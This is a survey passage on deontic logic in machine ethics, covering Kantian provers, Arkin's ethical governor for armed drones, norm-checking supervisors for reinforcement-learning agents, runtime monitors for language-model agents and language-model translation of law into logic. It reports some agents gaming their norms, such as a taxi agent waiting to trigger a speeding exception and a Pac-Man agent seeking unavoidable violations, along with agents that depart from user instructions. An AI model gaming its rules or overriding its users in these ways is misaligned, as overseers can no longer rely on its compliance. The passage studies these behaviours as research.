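Hatschka and colleagues compared their answer set program with SPINdle, a solver that Emery Neufeld and colleagues had used to check the moves of a learning agent in Pac-Man. Under a ban on eating ghosts, the agent ate an average of 0.031 ghosts per game with answer set programming and 0.043 with SPINdle, and the average running times were 6.7 and 10.1 seconds. When the ban covered only the blue ghost, the agent ate it less often with answer set programming than with SPINdle but won 90.6% of games instead of 94%, probably because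 the ban took priority over winning. The two teams encoded the norms differently, so the choice of solver may not explain all of these differences.

Bringsjord's group developed a more expressive logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus, which combines obligations with agents' beliefs and intentions and the way events unfold over time. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* places this calculus in a stack of ethical reasoners, above a layer that uses analogy and below one that adds a logic of conditionals.

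Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used this kind of calculus to automate the doctrine of double effect. Roughly, the doctrine permits an act with a harmful side effect if the good it does is great enough and the agent intends the harm neither as an end nor as a means. A doctor may give a dying patient morphine to relieve pain, knowing that it could shorten the patient's life, but not in order to shorten it. The dose could be the same in both cases, so a program that represents only acts and outcomes cannot distinguish them.

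An agent may have to deal with conflicting information as well as conflicting norms. In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) consider an agent that has to solve an ethical problem using reports from many other agents. Some of these reports will almost certainly contradict each other, so the agent has to adjudicate between them before it can reach a verdict.

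### Kant's test in a theorem prover

A designer can give a machine a general test for deriving norms instead of a list of them. Kant's universal law test requires people to act only on maxims that they could will everyone to follow. A maxim is the principle behind an action, such as "when I need money, I will falsely promise to repay a loan". On Christine Korsgaard's interpretation, a maxim fails if it would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone acted on it. The loan maxim fails because nobody would lend money if everyone made false promises to repay it. *Deontological Machine Ethics*, which proposed mechanizing Kant's test in 2005, suggested that the test might need additional "buttressing" rules.

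Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, added this test as an axiom to an existing embedding of Carmo and Jones's logic. A maxim has three parts, the circumstances c, the act a and the goal g:

- A person wills the maxim if they do a whenever c holds.
- The maxim is effective for a person if g is achieved exactly when that person wills the maxim.
- The maxim is not universalizable if it is ineffective whenever everyone wills it.
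- Maxims that are not universalizable are forbidden.

Singh found that the axiom leads to a contradiction if it applies to degenerate maxims, such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast". The axiom therefore covers only well-formed maxims, whose circumstances do not already contain the act or the goal. According to Singh, the philosophical literature had not discussed this condition. A human reader would ignore a degenerate maxim without noticing that the test needs a restriction, but a prover applies the axiom to every maxim the axiom covers.

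As Singh wanted, the system forbids lying, but it permits joking and it permits lying to a murderer about where the intended victim is. However, Isabelle's list of the assumptions used at each step shows a serious problem with the proofs. The proof against lying does not use the assumption that the maxim involves a lie, or the assumption that people stop believing a statement if everyone lies about it. The same steps would therefore forbid any well-formed maxim, including joking.

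The cause is the material conditional, which also ruined Mally's system. Singh's formula for a well-formed maxim requires not-(c → g) and not-(c → a) to hold in every world. But not-(c → g) is true only if c is true and g is false, so a well-formed maxim's circumstances must hold in every world and its act and goal must occur in none. Nobody ever wills such a maxim, so it is trivially true that the maxim is ineffective whenever everyone wills it, and it is therefore forbidden under the axiom. The system can still prove that joking is permissible, but only because the assumptions of that proof contradict the axiom.

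Singh's eight tests did not reveal this because none checks that the system permits something harmless. They check, for example, that obligations never conflict and that the system can forbid both false promises and killing. Singh's version passed all eight, while Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalization passed two.

Singh points out that the proof about the murderer does not use Korsgaard's assumptions, and admits that people can tailor their maxims to pass Kant's test. For example, "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money" passes because very few people are called John Doe.

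Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, avoids such tailoring by leaving the circumstances out of the maxim, which consists only of an act and a purpose. In Olson's Formula of the Universal Law Logic, the agent wills the maxim together with a law under which everyone who has the same purpose acts in the same way. If this leads to a contradiction, the maxim is forbidden. Olson proves by hand that three maxims are forbidden, using these background premises:

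| Maxim | Background premises |
|---|---|
| Make a false promise to get money for travel | Someone else wants travel money. A promise brings in money only if the other person believes it. People believe promises only if nobody makes false ones. |
| Murder a rival candidate to get a secure job | Someone else wants the job. Murdering a rival makes your job secure only if nobody murders you. |
| Never help anyone, to have time for leisure | Everyone wants leisure. Nobody can live without help from others. |

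The verdicts are right, and the explicit premises make it easy to see what they depend on. The last premise about promises is far too strong, since it means that a single false promise anywhere destroys all trust. The agent's own false promise would then be enough to stop people believing it, so the plan fails and the contradiction follows even without the universal law. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional failures and plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most".

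The result about helping is also odd, given that this logic is designed to judge people's reasons. In the logic, an act is obligatory for a purpose if omitting it for that purpose is forbidden. Olson therefore derives a duty to help someone in order to have time for leisure.

Olson also argues, without a formal proof, that the logic would permit a surgeon to cut into a willing patient to save the patient's life. But under one of the logic's rules, anyone who wills p also wills q if p → q holds, and the proofs apply this rule to background facts as well as logical truths. Suppose one of those facts is that the patient is not yet cured. "The patient is cured → q" is then true for every q, because its first half is false. A surgeon who wills the cure therefore wills every q and its negation, which is a contradiction, so the logic forbids the operation. Recording when each fact holds would avoid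 this, since the patient's illness before the operation would not conflict with the cure afterwards.

Both systems also depend on how people describe their actions. Olson notes that a murder might pass the test if the agent described it as destroying a collection of cells. Neither a prover nor a better definition of "if" can correct this problem. However, testing the prover on a harmless maxim would have exposed the errors in how both systems treat "if".

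## Robot and agent architectures that check actions against norms

A theorem prover can show that the care robot ought to stay out of the bedroom, but the robot will stay out only if something connects that conclusion to its motors. In most designs, one part, such as a planner or a learned policy, proposes an action, and another part compares the action with stored norms and then passes it on, changes it or blocks it. The part that proposes actions does not need access to the norms, so engineers can add a checker to an existing machine and later replace the norms without rebuilding the rest.

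Checking actions against norms works best where doing nothing is safe. It is usually safe for a drone to hold its fire, but not for a care robot to do nothing when its patient has fallen.

### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan built the best-known checker in 2009, for armed military robots. They called it an ethical governor, after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe limits. It sits between the system that generates the robot's behaviour and the hardware that carries it out, and it examines every proposal to use lethal force in four stages:

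1. Evidence: a module turns sensor readings, mission data and the proposed action into statements such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
2. Prohibitions: an interpreter tests these statements against every active prohibition. If any prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack.
3. Obligations: the interpreter looks for an active obligation to attack. If it finds none, the governor blocks the attack.
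4. Proportionality: the governor searches for a weapon and a release position that would destroy the target with the least harm to others.

The prohibitions come from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement, while the obligations come only from the rules of engagement. SDL permits whatever is not forbidden, but because of the third stage, the governor blocks an attack unless the rules of engagement also require it, so killing is never optional.

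The proportionality search starts with the most effective weapon. It discards release positions that would break a prohibition and, from the rest, picks the one with the lowest estimated casualties and damage. If that position would still cause too much harm for the target's military importance, the search moves to a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, the governor blocks the attack. A table sets the limits, from no collateral damage for the least important targets to high collateral damage for the most important ones. Arkin and his co-authors made up these values for their demonstration.

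They tested the governor on a simulated drone whose controller proposed attacking every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers have gathered for a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, which the laws of war protect, so the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason to the drone's planner.

In the other scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out the attack as a whole, and the rules of engagement require attacks on convoys. The governor rejects positions from which a 500-pound bomb would damage either building. It then finds a position that would leave both undamaged but might kill the people in the taxi. The table permits some collateral damage for this target, so the drone may attack.

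The architecture settles the hardest moral question in either scenario, the possible death in the taxi, with a table of invented limits rather than deontic reasoning. The hospital rule covers only damage to the building. In the sample weapon data, the bomb damages buildings within 500 feet but can kill bystanders within 2,000 feet. A position could therefore satisfy the rule and still endanger patients, who would then count only in the casualty estimate.

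Deontic logic is the design's method for applying constraints, but the prototype used ordinary propositional logic, with "prohibition" and "obligation" as labels attached to the formulas rather than operators inside them. These labels were enough because the prototype's stages run in a fixed order that settles every conflict in favour of the prohibition. That order would be wrong for the care robot, because norm 1, which forbids entering uninvited, would block it at the second stage, before the interpreter had checked norm 4, which requires it to enter after a fall.

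The governor also depends on accurate identification of targets, which its designers called a major assumption. Their design requires the robot's perception system to assign each target a degree of certainty, and it rules out attacks when that certainty is below a set threshold. In both scenarios the drone identified the enemy correctly. If it had mistaken farm lorries for an enemy convoy, with certainty above the threshold, it would have attacked the wrong people even if every later stage had worked as designed.

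### The normative supervisor

A fixed order of stages cannot represent exceptions that depend on the situation. In 2021 Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used defeasible deontic logic instead. They attached a checker, the normative supervisor, to a Pac-Man agent trained by reinforcement learning. Pac-Man eats food pellets in a maze with two wandering ghosts. Colliding with a ghost normally loses the game, but after Pac-Man eats a power pellet the ghosts become "scared", and eating one earns 200 points. The "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts, and those points give the agent a strong incentive to break it.

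The supervisor intervenes before every move:

1. The agent sends it the state of the game and a list of possible moves.
2. A translator turns the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts into facts, and adds rules about what counts as what. For example, if a scared ghost could reach the square to the north, moving north counts as eating it.
3. The prover SPINdle works out which moves are forbidden. Given the rule in the previous step, a ban on eating ghosts becomes a ban on moving north.
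4. The supervisor removes the forbidden moves, and the agent picks whichever remaining move its training rates highest.

In a longer set of tests, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, ran 1,000 games under each set of norms:

| Norms | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
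| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Eat no ghosts and avoid power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With the ban on eating ghosts, the agent scored fewer points but won almost as often. Most of the remaining violations happened when Pac-Man was trapped between two scared ghosts and had no compliant move. In the 2021 tests, the same kind of agent ate no ghosts in 100 games, so a short test can miss such cases.

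The last row shows a weakness of filtering. An agent should be able to obey a ban on power pellets with little loss in performance, because Pac-Man can win without eating any. But this agent was trained without the ban, so it kept rating the forbidden square highest. When the supervisor removed that move, the next best was sometimes to stand still, and Pac-Man could stay stuck until a ghost ate him.

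If every move breaks a norm, the supervisor looks for the least bad one. For each move, it assumes that the move is obligatory, counts the rules that then apply and subtracts the rules that the assumption defeats. It chooses the move with the highest score, and the agent's training settles ties. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who discussed conflicts among Vedic commands and preferred the norm that conflicts with the fewest others. Counting is a crude measure because a trivial norm counts as much as a serious one, and an engineer who splits a norm into two equivalent rules doubles its weight.

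The score can account for contrary-to-duty obligations. Neufeld and colleagues added the norm that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, he must do so while standing still, which has the same form as the rule about gentle murder. They then replayed a position in which every move risked eating a ghost. Moving east or west would break both norms and stopping would break only one, so the supervisor recommended stopping and recorded a violation.

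SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average to reach its conclusions in the vegan Pac-Man games, and ranking the non-compliant moves took about 46 milliseconds. That is fast enough for Pac-Man, but the theories rarely had more than 50 rules, and a household robot would need many more.

### Filtering actions or training on violations

A filter can block a forbidden action, but it does not steer the agent away from situations where every available action is forbidden. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose route crosses private land. A filter stops the car at the boundary and makes it turn back, whereas a car that had learned it was banned from the land could have chosen another route from the start.

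Neufeld therefore used the same prover during training. Whenever SPINdle proves that the agent's action is forbidden, the agent receives a penalty. The agent learns separate estimates of its future score and its future penalties, and gives priority to avoiding penalties. Neufeld proved that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies minimize expected violations, because doubling every penalty doubles every total, so designers do not have to decide how many points a violation is worth.

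These are the results on a small grid with one ghost, over 1,000 test games:

| Penalties in training | Filter during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| yes | no | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| no | yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0.000 |
| yes | yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

With training alone, the agent committed about one violation in every seven games. Filtering alone removed the violations but ruined the agent's play. Using both gave the most wins and the highest score, and the agent ate only one ghost in 1,000 games. This happened when Pac-Man collided with the ghost just as he reached the power pellet.

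Giving strict priority to avoiding violations can have an absurd result. In a larger maze, the agent had to estimate future penalties from a few features of the game, and one version spent the whole game at its starting point, where it could not break any norm.

Training on penalties also loses distinctions that can be expressed in deontic logic. If a stronger norm overrides a weaker one, the agent receives no penalty for breaking the weaker one, so it has no reason to avoid situations where the two conflict. This is right for a driver who speeds to get a dying child to hospital, but less so for an agent that caused the emergency. Contrary-to-duty obligations are even harder to capture, because an agent that violates its original duty receives the same penalty whether or not it makes amends. If the care robot learned this way, it would have no incentive to announce itself after entering uninvited.

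Researchers have since tried to remove these limits. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) extends the method with violation counting. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) adapts a technique from safe reinforcement learning so that the agent minimizes penalties for violations. Its case studies include contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and duties with time limits.

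### Letting stakeholders argue about exceptions

All these designs require someone to settle the norms and their exceptions in advance. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* instead describes a design in which several stakeholders supply arguments about when a norm applies. In the thesis's metaphor, Pinocchio is a learner who pursues rewards, and Jiminy Cricket is the adviser who tells him when he has done wrong.

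The main example is a self-driving taxi that has stopped on a road where stopping is forbidden. The taxi company's model supplies an argument that taxis are an exception. The law enforcement model supplies a counterargument that there is a parking space nearby. A program then accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects any arguments that the accepted ones attack, and repeats. It accepts the parking argument and rejects the exception, so the norm still applies and the taxi receives a violation signal.

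The taxi learns from these signals much as Neufeld's agent does. It first narrows its options to the actions with the fewest expected violations, then takes the one with the highest expected reward. Suppose stopping on the road to collect a passenger is worth 100 points and speeding to a parking space is worth 80, but both are violations. If driving to the space at the speed limit is worth 60 and driving more slowly is worth 40, the taxi drives at the limit.

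In a simple simulated town, the taxi learned to avoid violations and earned 77 of a possible 79 points. In a variant with no penalty for waiting before the pick-up, it earned the maximum by waiting until evening to collect its passenger, because one argument allowed speeding in the evening with a late passenger on board. The thesis calls this norm avoidance. The taxi broke no rule, so the violation count stayed at zero, but it brought about the exception for its own benefit. A care robot that earned rewards in the bedroom could similarly learn to wait for the patient to fall.

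Neufeld and colleagues had seen something similar in Pac-Man, using a norm that forbade eating ghosts until the first violation, then allowed it for the rest of the game. Over 1,000 games, the agent committed 55 violations and ate 97 ghosts, compared with about 43 ghosts under the plain ban. They think the agent had learned to get into positions where eating a ghost was unavoidable because it could earn extra points after a violation.

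The Pinocchio design also gives up one of the main advantages of a separate checker, which is that new norms can be added without retraining. The company can remove the stakeholders' models once training ends, which keeps their reasoning private, and an operator can still override the status of a norm the taxi was trained on. But adding a new norm requires retraining, whereas the filter in the Pac-Man experiments reads its norms afresh at every move.

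### Moral rebel agents and simulated consequences

A checker can also change an agent's plan instead of blocking a single step. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) studies agents that depart from a user's instructions for moral reasons. In the paper's simulation, a user tells a rescue vehicle to save one of five victims before a deadline. The vehicle can carry two people, so it could pick up someone else on the way. Some areas are hazardous, and entering them violates a norm.

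Muñoz-Avila and colleagues compared five designs in 1,000 random scenarios. In the version summarized here, driving through a hazard took no extra time:

| Design | Picks up extra victims | Avoids hazards | Protects the assigned rescue | Assigned victim saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | no | no | no | 100% |
| Utilitarian | yes | no | no | 63.3% |
| Deontic | no | yes | no | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | yes | yes | no | 50.7% |
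| Dutiful | yes | yes | yes | 81.1% |

The designs that avoid hazards never violated the norm, but obeying it meant failing to save almost a fifth of the assigned victims. The amoral vehicle saved every assigned victim. This disadvantage was hidden in the other version of the experiment, where hazards slowed the vehicle down. There the deontic design saved more assigned victims than the amoral one, 81.3% against 72.6%, because the norm happened to keep it on faster routes. Whether obeying the norm justifies leaving victims unsaved depends on why the areas are off limits, which the simulation does not represent.

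Muñoz-Avila and colleagues favour the dutiful design, which makes a detour only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time. It saved an average of 1.54 people per mission, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic design. They take this as evidence that keeping commitments is a separate part of moral decision-making. At least some of the difference can be explained more simply by how far ahead the designs look. Before making a detour, the utilitarian designs compare the present situation with the moment just after they pick up the extra victim, so they don't count the assigned victim's death if the delay causes it later. The dutiful design looks further ahead, and a utilitarian design that looked equally far would often make the same choice.

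The roboticist Alan Winfield based a different architecture on this kind of prediction. His robots have a consequence engine, which uses a built-in simulation of the robot and its surroundings to predict how each possible action would affect the robot and anyone nearby. The engine then steers the robot away from harmful outcomes. In one experiment, a small robot moved to intercept another, which stood in for a person about to fall into a hole. When two of these stand-ins were in danger at once, the robot sometimes dithered between them and saved neither.

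A consequence engine could send the care robot to a fallen patient without norm 4, provided it predicted what would happen if nobody came. It would have more trouble with norm 1, because an uninvited visit may do no harm that a simulation can detect. The two approaches can work together. In 2019 Winfield, Paul Bremner, Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher published a design that avoids unethical actions at the planning stage. Neufeld and colleagues point out that this design cannot reason with defeasible rules, and in 2022 they suggested using their own supervisor as a last-minute check on such a planner.

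### Rule checkers for language-model agents

This architecture has a new use in language-model agents, which act by calling software tools, for example to send messages, install programs or move data. A checker can intercept each call before it takes effect. Putting the rules in the agent's instructions is less reliable, because the model may misread or ignore some of them.

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticRei, a checker that uses deontic rules. It reduces each call to who is acting, what the action is and what it affects, then looks up the rules and permits or blocks the call. It also blocks any call that no rule permits, so an agent needs strong permission for everything it does. If the checker has an error, it blocks the call too.

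AgenticRei ranks conflicting rules explicitly, much as the superiority relation does in defeasible logic. For instance, a company may forbid exports of regulated data but give priority to a rule that permits them for agents with a credential from its compliance office. AgenticRei also uses constitutive norms. If a children's cancer record counts as a health record, and health records count as protected information, a single ban on reading protected information covers both kinds of record.

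In preliminary measurements on one machine, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds, of which the logical query took less than one. Reasoning is therefore fast enough to check every call, at least for rules of this kind. The prototype did not verify the cryptographic signatures on credentials, which would take additional time.

Obligations are harder to enforce than prohibitions. Suppose an agent may install software but must then notify the head of security. AgenticRei permits the installation, sets a deadline for the notice and adds a reminder to the result that the agent receives. If the agent misses the deadline, the system raises an alert. It can stop the agent from acting but cannot make the agent send the notice. *MENTOR* (2026), which describes another checker, adds that a failed attempt need not count as meeting an obligation. For example, a care robot that ought to call a nurse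 has not done so if the phone line was dead.

Other checkers use different rule languages. FORGE, the monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), uses Datalog, in which every query always gets an answer, and sends the agent an explanation when it blocks an action. The system in *VIGIL* (2026) checks the whole run instead of one call at a time, so it can enforce rules about the order of actions. It is hard to say which checker works best. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) lists four more, each introduced with its developers' own benchmark.

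A richer rule language may not help if the agent's records lack the information the rules need. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replayed recorded runs from existing security benchmarks through several monitors. It concluded that the monitors' value depended as much on what the records contained as on what the rules could express. If a log does not show whether an instruction came from the user or from a web page the agent was reading, no monitor can enforce a rule that treats the two differently.

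## Turning norms written in ordinary language into logic

A checker can only apply norms that someone has written in a formal language. Formalizing the care robot's four norms takes a morning, but formalizing a legal code is slow and tiring. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) reports that an experienced coder usually gets through four to five pages a day, and that burnout is a serious concern. The daily rate is anecdotal, but an experiment with Italian legal texts found a similar one of about four seconds per character, or two hours for an ordinary page. Only 14 of the 30 recruits coded accurately enough to take part in the timed stage.

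Encoding mistakes can do a lot of harm, because a machine repeats them in every case. Australia's "robodebt" system, which compared government records to find people who had received too much welfare money, contained legal errors. It raised hundreds of thousands of debts that people did not owe, and the government settled a class action for more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars.

### How far coders agree

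Careful coders can encode the same statute in very different rules, because its meaning does not determine a single encoding. In an Australian experiment reported by Horner and colleagues, three legally trained coders encoded the same sections of the Copyright Act in defeasible deontic logic. When they worked alone in the first week, between 0% and 10% of their terms were identical, and none of their rules were. In the second week, they met for two hours to agree on a vocabulary, then encoded some other sections separately. About 85% of their terms now had the same meaning, but only 26% to 53% of their rules did.

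Some of the differences were harmless, such as whether a coder treated "research or study" as one term or two, but others could change a verdict. The Act gives authors a rental right in literary works "other than a computer program". One coder made "it is not a computer program" a condition of the right. Another wrote a general rule granting the right and a stronger rule that makes an exception for programs. The two versions agree when the facts include whether the work is a program. If that fact is missing, the first version does not grant the right, because defeasible logic requires proof of every condition, including negative ones. The second version does grant it, because nothing has triggered the exception.

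The care robot's designers face the same choice. They could forbid the robot to enter if the patient has not fallen, or they could impose a general ban on entering, with an exception for falls. If the fall sensor fails, the robot may enter under the first rule but not under the second.

### Rules in restricted English

One way to make encoding easier is to write the norms in a form of English so restricted that software can translate it. SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns they are meant to cover, have this form. Their main keywords are "when", "then" and "unless", so lawyers and ethicists can help to write them without learning any logic. A rule for the care robot might be:

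*When* the robot is at the bedroom door and has no invitation, *then* it stays out, *unless* the patient has fallen, in which case it enters.

Let d stand for "the robot is at the door without an invitation", and let e and f stand, as before, for "the robot enters uninvited" and "the patient has fallen". In defeasible logic the sentence becomes two rules and a ranking:

- s1: d ⇒O not-e
- s2: d, f ⇒O e
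- Superiority: s2 > s1

The word "unless" supplies the ranking that the original list of norms lacked. The engineer can also use it to ask about exceptions, since a nurse who has never seen a superiority relation can still say when a robot should ignore a closed door.

But "unless" ranks only the parts of a single rule. When that rule conflicts with a separate one, such as a ban on entering while the patient is dressing, the designers still have to find the conflict and decide which rule takes priority.

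### Drafting defeasible rules with language models

SLEEC suits norms that people are writing for the first time. For the large body of rules that already exists in ordinary legal prose, researchers have turned to language models. Horner and colleagues tested this on the complaint-handling rules in Australia's Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code. Their method had three steps:

1. A model cut the text into snippets. Some articles of the code run to four or five pages, and a model that receives so much at once tends to leave things out. If the snippets are too short, however, it has trouble reusing terms. Lists of more than two items were therefore divided, while shorter ones stayed whole.
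2. A second prompt asked a model to encode one snippet. It contained three worked examples and told the model to name the basic statements, find the if-then structure, identify the obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and only then write the rules.
3. The researchers judged the result by six questions.

The first question concerns the snippet as a whole, and the other five concern each rule:

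- Do the rules cover everything in the snippet?
- Is the rule well formed and not redundant?
- Does it have a sensible meaning that the text supports?
- Are the obligations, permissions and negations in the right places?
- Are its conditions right?
- Do its terms have clear names, reused where appropriate?

A clause about closing complaints shows what can go wrong. The supplier may close a complaint only if the customer consents or if the supplier has complied with certain other clauses. Writing ⇒P for a rule whose conclusion is a permission, a good rule for the first case is:

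complaint, consent ⇒P close

An early version of the prompt produced this instead:

complaint, consent ⇒O close

The faulty rule obliges the supplier to close every complaint as soon as the customer consents. This error disappeared when the researchers improved the prompt. Another output contained the correct permissions but omitted the ban (complaint ⇒O not-close) to which they were exceptions. Without the ban, closing a complaint is never forbidden, so the permissions make no difference.

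Another output included the ban, but only if the customer had not consented and the supplier had complied with none of the other clauses. A program could apply this version only after proving all four negative facts, so a supplier with incomplete records would be under no ban, even though the version sounds like a faithful paraphrase. The simple rule complaint ⇒O not-close is better, because the permission can then act as an exception to it.

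The exception works fully only if the permission is ranked above the ban. Without a ranking, the two rules block each other once the customer has consented, as the unranked norms 1 and 4 did after a fall. Horner and colleagues left this ranking, called the superiority relation, out of their experiments because they rarely needed it for their data.

### Scoring the drafts

The researchers turned the answers into two scores. For the first, each rule earns 0.2 points for each of the last five questions it passes, and marking stops at the first failure. A snippet's score is the average over its rules, halved if the rules leave something out. Suppose a model writes two rules for a snippet. The first rule is perfect and earns 1. The second has a wrong condition, so it passes three questions and earns 0.6. The snippet scores 0.8, or 0.4 if a rule is missing. The stricter score counts only perfect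 snippets, so this snippet would get 0.

The stricter score is more useful for a machine that acts on the rules. Under the lenient score, the rule that turned a permission into an obligation would still get 0.4, because it is well formed and about the right subject. A snippet with flawless permissions but no ban would get 0.5.

The researchers also compared the models' rules with an existing encoding by human experts, which contains 52 rules for these sections. A match means that both the conditions and the conclusion have the same meaning:

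| Set-up | Model | Rules written | Rules that match | Share of the 52 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One snippet at a time | o3 | 57 | 36 | 69% |
| One snippet at a time | o4-mini | 51 | 30 | 58% |
| One snippet at a time | DeepSeek-R1 | 47 | 31 | 60% |
| One snippet at a time | GPT-4o | 47 | 32 | 62% |
| All snippets at once | o4-mini | 47 | 36 | 69% |
| All snippets at once | GPT-4o | 36 | 29 | 56% |
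| Extra training on 44 other snippets | GPT-4o | 45 | 36 | 69% |
| One model names terms, another writes rules | DeepSeek-R1, then GPT-4o | 44 | 29 | 56% |

Even the best set-ups missed about 30% of the experts' rules. One pass of extra training on the examples improved GPT-4o, but further passes made it worse, as expected with so little data. Dividing the work between two models did not help, apparently because the second could not recover from the first one's poor choice of terms. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the figures are a poor guide to how well a current model would do.

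The types of error may remain relevant longer than the percentages. In the comparison with the experts' encoding, the models always chose the right label (obligation, permission or prohibition) but had trouble with conditions and vocabulary. For example, the experts used one term for complaints that the supplier can resolve within 15 days, while the models invented a new variant in almost every snippet. A reasoner treats "resolve in 15 days" and "resolved by 15 days" as unrelated statements, so a fact recorded under one name does not trigger a rule that uses the other. When given a list of earlier terms, the models reused more of them, but often in the wrong places.

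Cross-references failed in a similar way. The clause about closing complaints depends on compliance with other clauses. The models created a term for "clause (c) has been complied with", but none of the rules they wrote for clause (c) had that term as its conclusion, so the permission that relied on it could never apply. Someone checking the rules one at a time would probably have found nothing wrong.

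Some of the models' apparent errors were in fact the experts' errors. Under one clause, customers receive certain information if they are unhappy with the timing or want urgent treatment. The experts encoded only the first condition, so when some models encoded both, the comparison counted the extra rules as mistakes. The size of the standard is also in doubt. Dragoni and colleagues, who had used it to test an earlier translation method, counted 36 rules, while Horner and colleagues counted 52.

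One of the worked examples in the prompt is also questionable. Under the clause, certain suppliers must not disclose personal information about a complaint unless this is required to manage a complaint with the industry ombudsman, or unless the customer consents. The model answer turns the first exception into a duty to disclose the information whenever the ombudsman asks. The law may well contain such a duty somewhere, but an exception to a ban only permits disclosure. A language model that learned from this example would learn to confuse P and O, which the researchers count as an error elsewhere.

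### Do programs answer better than plain reading?

Language models can also apply rules directly, which raises the question of whether translating the rules into logic first makes their answers more accurate. *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 questions about American federal taxes, airline baggage fees, state housing law and immigration appeals. Each question comes with the relevant rules and the facts of a case. Some answers are sums of money and others are yes or no. A typical tax question asks whether it follows from the statute that Alice's total exemption for 2015 is $4,000.

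The benchmark uses "deontic reasoning" to mean applying rules to cases. The programs need no operators for obligation or permission, and the questions do not test what someone ought to do after breaking a rule, so a model could calculate every baggage fee correctly and still mishandle the care robot's duty to announce itself.

The researchers compared three methods. A model could answer directly, or write a program in Prolog, a language whose programs consist of facts and if-then rules, and let a solver compute the answer. In the third method it wrote Prolog after seeing some worked examples. On the hardest questions, the effect of the program depended heavily on the subject:

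| Model | Airline fees: direct | Airline fees: Prolog | Airline fees: Prolog with examples | Yes/no tax: direct | Yes/no tax: Prolog with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 37.8 | 18.5 | 90.8 | 59.5 | 29.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 85.8 | 70.0 | 28.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.9 | 2.5 | 77.9 | 25.8 | 24.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 28.4 | 40.2 | 52.3 | 54.0 | 28.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 41.5 | 30.3 | 39.1 |
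| Qwen3-235B | 12.8 | 4.6 | 22.9 | 66.5 | 37.8 |

The airline figures are percentages of correct answers. The tax figures are macro-F1 scores, which give equal weight to the "yes" and "no" cases and run from 0 to 100. Prolog improved the airline results of all eight general-purpose models in the study when they had worked examples, but worsened those of seven when they didn't. On the yes/no tax questions, seven of the eight did worse with Prolog, with or without examples.

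A likely reason is that every baggage question uses the same policies and the same kind of calculation, so a worked example is almost a template for the next program. The tax questions concern different sections of the statute, and an example about one section helps less with another. The hard tax set also has only 30 questions, and most of its scores have a margin of error of at least 15 points in either direction.

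On housing law, all eight models scored higher when they wrote Prolog than when they answered directly, but none reached 50, roughly the score expected from random guessing if the two answers were equally common. Several models scored around 20 when answering directly, so they were consistently wrong rather than just unsure. This is possible because the questions were picked for their difficulty.

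The way the researchers built the benchmark may also favour Prolog. They had a language model write a reference program for each question, gave it a second attempt if the first failed, and discarded the question if neither program produced the right answer. Questions that are hard to translate into Prolog are therefore less likely to be in the benchmark.

A faulty program often does not run and so gives no answer, while a model that answers directly nearly always gives one. For a robot designed to stop and ask a human when it has no proof, a crash is much safer than a wrong answer. However, many of the Prolog failures were programs that ran but gave a wrong result.

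The test is harder than most uses of logic in machines because the model has to translate the rules into logic again for each case. A designer would normally translate the rulebook once, check it, and then add only the facts of each new case. On tax cases, translating the statute in advance and supplying similar worked cases greatly improves performance.

### Letting the model search the rules

*DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, leaves the rules in English but changes how the model reads them. The statute is stored in a file instead of being included whole in the prompt. The model searches the file with ordinary computer commands, reads the passages it selects and runs small programs for the arithmetic. The software that lets the model do this is called a harness.

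GPT-5.2's accuracy on the tax calculations rose from 30% to 60% with its best harness, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 36% to 54%. The paper concludes that harnesses help frontier models but make weaker, openly available ones worse. Qwen3.5-35B, for example, fell from 34% to 11%.

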